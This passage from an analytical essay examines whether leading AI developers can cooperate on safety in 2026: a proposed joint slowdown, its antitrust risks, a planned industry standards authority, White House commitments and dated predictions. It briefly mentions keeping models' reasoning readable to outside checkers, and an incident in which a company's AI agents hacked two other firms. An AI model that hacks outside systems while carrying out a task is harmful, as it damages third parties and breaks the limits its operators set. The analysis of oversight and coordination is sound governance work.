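Evaluators with access to training could verify a promise not to train against the reasoning, but the companies appear to have made no such promise to each other.

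### Slowing development

Agreement in principle came quickly in 2026. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

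Endorsing a slowdown, like signing the elections accord, requires little sacrifice from a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes carrying out a slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, since a lab that slows alone risks losing to its rivals. Whether that description fits depends on what a company expects to happen if it races ahead while the others hold back.

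Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a company gets 2 if all companies slow down, −10 if it slows down alone and −8 if all race. If it gets 6 for racing while the others slow down, it should race however much it trusts them. If it thinks its own reckless model could ruin it too, so that racing alone gets it only 1, it should slow down when it thinks the chance that the others will slow down is above two in three. Persuading managers that their own models endanger them could therefore do more to get companies to slow down than building trust between them.

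There is little evidence that AI developers have actually slowed down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July hacking incident forced the company to pause training, but the pause was not part of any agreement. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposes laws that would require outside testing and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. By early December the leading developers appeared to have published no shared limit on how fast any of them may go.

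Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. Some people also distrust the proposal itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning. A slowdown hurts the leader less than it hurts a company trying to catch up, and may even protect its lead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel". Anthropic can answer that it took on the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which gives up some of its secrecy and does nothing to hold back a rival.

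OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning an industry regulator, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), they hope to launch it by early 2027 and are modelling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it when a draft White House order stalled. The authority would lack the government backing that seems to have made the nuclear industry's inspections work, and nobody has yet explained how it would punish a member.

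The Trump administration did obtain a voluntary pledge, a four-point plan that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the plan as focused on independent audits and internal controls. Unlike the elections accord, it sets deadlines. Companies must set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

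### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Courts are most suspicious of agreements to raise prices or limit output. Provenance standards raise few such worries, because a shared file format doesn't limit how many pictures anyone sells.

Sharing warnings is fairly safe too. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that well-designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to break the law. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) still wants clearer legal protection for companies that share. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would provide it to companies that exchange threat information and coordinate defences in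 good faith. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) stresses that price-fixing and monopolisation would stay illegal.

An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google on behalf of other paying users. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

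A 1978 Supreme Court ruling helps the plaintiffs. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work endangered the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could reply that they would still compete and were only agreeing to test models properly. That defence fits a shared testing standard much better than a shared limit on how fast they develop AI. The plaintiffs also have to prove there was an agreement, and several chief executives publicly praising the same essay may not be enough.

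The companies have disagreed about whether they need legal protection to coordinate. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the three labs could coordinate on safety without a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

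These positions are easier to reconcile if sharing warnings and agreeing on speed are separate questions. Companies can probably share warnings legally, but agreements on speed probably put them at legal risk. PRIA, a site that summarises legislation, describes a Senate bill, S. 5105, that would protect both, including agreements to delay or limit AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition.

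### The six features side by side

The entries in this table are judgements, and a specialist might move several of them by a step.

| Task | Cost of going first | Competitive loss | Outside checking | Partial value | Private gain | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking images | Low | Low | Easy for credentials | Good against careless users | Modest | Required in the EU and California |
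| Marking text | Low | Possibly high | Hard without the detector | Good against careless users | Small | Required in the EU |
| Matching child abuse images | Low | None | Partial, from report counts | High | High | US law requires reporting, not searching |
| Terrorist content database | Low | None | Hard | High | Moderate | EU law requires removal on official orders |
| Warning rivals of outside attacks | Low | Low | Hard | High | High | Probably allowed |
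| Reporting one's own failures | Moderate | Moderate | Hard | High | Small | Probably allowed |
| Testing a rival's released models | Low | Low | Easy once published | High | Modest | Probably allowed |
| Keeping reasoning readable | Low now, may rise | Possibly high | Very hard | High for each company | Moderate | None |
| Slowing development | Very high | Very high | Hard without inspectors | Low if others race | Small, except for the leader | Antitrust risk |

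Competitive loss matches what companies have done better than any other column. Rivals took part voluntarily, though often carelessly, where the loss is low, but they waited for a law or have only made statements where it may be high. Outside checking matches less well, since companies share attack warnings that outsiders can't verify.

### Does easy cooperation lead to hard cooperation?

Some people expect the easy cases to prepare companies for the hard ones. Cooperation on media gave rivals a working standards body, contracts that avoid antitrust trouble, and staff who know their counterparts. The Forum has also developed step by step. It began in July 2023, agreed on information sharing in 2025, and was pooling evidence of copying by 2026. Three of its members are now planning a standards authority, which nobody could have set up in a week. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google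 Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* confirms that talks about it began before Amodei's essay.

If this view is right, the companies with the most practice should do best on harder tasks. The early evidence goes against it. Anthropic, which C2PA doesn't list as a member, was the first to bring in embedded evaluators, while Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did worst in the labelling audits. Two companies are too few to settle this. If C2PA's steering members are no quicker than Anthropic or xAI to accept inspection over the next two years, that would count heavily against the view.

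The record on image marking gives some reason for pessimism about harder problems. Marking images threatened no product, cost little and was easy to check, and most of the leading developers had promised to do it. Even so, Instagram missed most of the test images, and many companies had no public detector when the law began to require one. A company that neglects an easy promise seems unlikely to keep a harder one, particularly if rivals can't tell whether it has.

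The pessimists' argument is weak because it assumes that companies neglect problems that are hard, when they may neglect problems they think are unimportant. A chief executive who ignores labels may still give safety his full attention after his company's agents have hacked two other firms. American nuclear operators, for example, founded their inspection institute within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. The pessimists would be wrong if the companies with poor labelling records, especially Meta, met the White House deadlines with evidence that outsiders could check.

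The remaining position is that the two cases differ too much for a good or bad record on watermarks to be evidence about a pause. Image marking and slowing development are at opposite ends of almost every column in the table. Companies now face legal pressure to mark images and may face penalties for agreeing to slow down. Product teams handle labels, while the chief executive and the board would have to decide on a slowdown.

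This position would be wrong if the features in the table predicted how companies behave on tasks they haven't yet attempted. The table implies that warnings about outside attacks should spread furthest, followed by tests of released models, reports of a company's own failures, firm promises to keep models' reasoning readable and, last, a joint slowdown. If that order held until the end of 2028, the media record would have been useful for prediction. The effect of competitive loss would have carried over, with trust between companies playing a smaller part. That seems the most likely outcome, but the evidence for it is slight.

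### Few cases and the same companies

All six members of the Forum signed the elections accord and were among the first seven companies to make the White House commitments in 2023. Five sit on C2PA's steering committee. Three, counting Google for YouTube and Meta for Facebook, also started the terrorism database. Counting each scheme as a separate test therefore exaggerates the evidence.

A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a sense of how much. After s successes in n tries, it puts the chance of success next time at

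(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, counting the six schemes as six successes would give the next one a 7 in 8 chance of success. If their shared membership makes them worth only two independent tries, the chance is 3 in 4. With no evidence, it is 1 in 2. The rule also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute, and it is generous to call some of these schemes successes.

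There is a selection problem as well. Outsiders hear about cooperation that companies announce, and rarely about talks that collapsed.

### Predictions that can fail

The chances below are rough and follow from the pattern in the table.

| Prediction | Check on | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All six companies that signed the White House plan say they have met its deadlines | 28 February 2027 | 75% |
| Fewer than three of the six publish what their outside evaluators may inspect | 30 June 2027 | 60% |
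| If the Standards Authority opens, its rules give it no power to block a member's release | At launch | 80% |
| Two leading developers publish tests of each other's models during 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 55% |
| The Forum publishes no count of members' reports about their own models' failures | 31 December 2027 | 80% |
| No leading developers adopt a joint rule on readable reasoning that outsiders check | 31 December 2027 | 85% |
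| No leading developers adopt a joint numerical limit on the pace of development unless a government takes part | 31 December 2027 | 90% |

The last prediction is the most informative, because a joint limit without government involvement would contradict both the pessimists and the pattern in the table. The first provides little evidence about safety by itself, because companies have usually been willing to announce that they kept a promise. It is more useful when compared with the next row.

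The Banks–Schiff bill would provide another test if Congress passes it. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, said that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026)). If the Forum's members are sharing no more about their own failures a year after the bill becomes law than before, antitrust law was probably never the main obstacle. The Forum would have to publish figures on this sharing for anyone to check.
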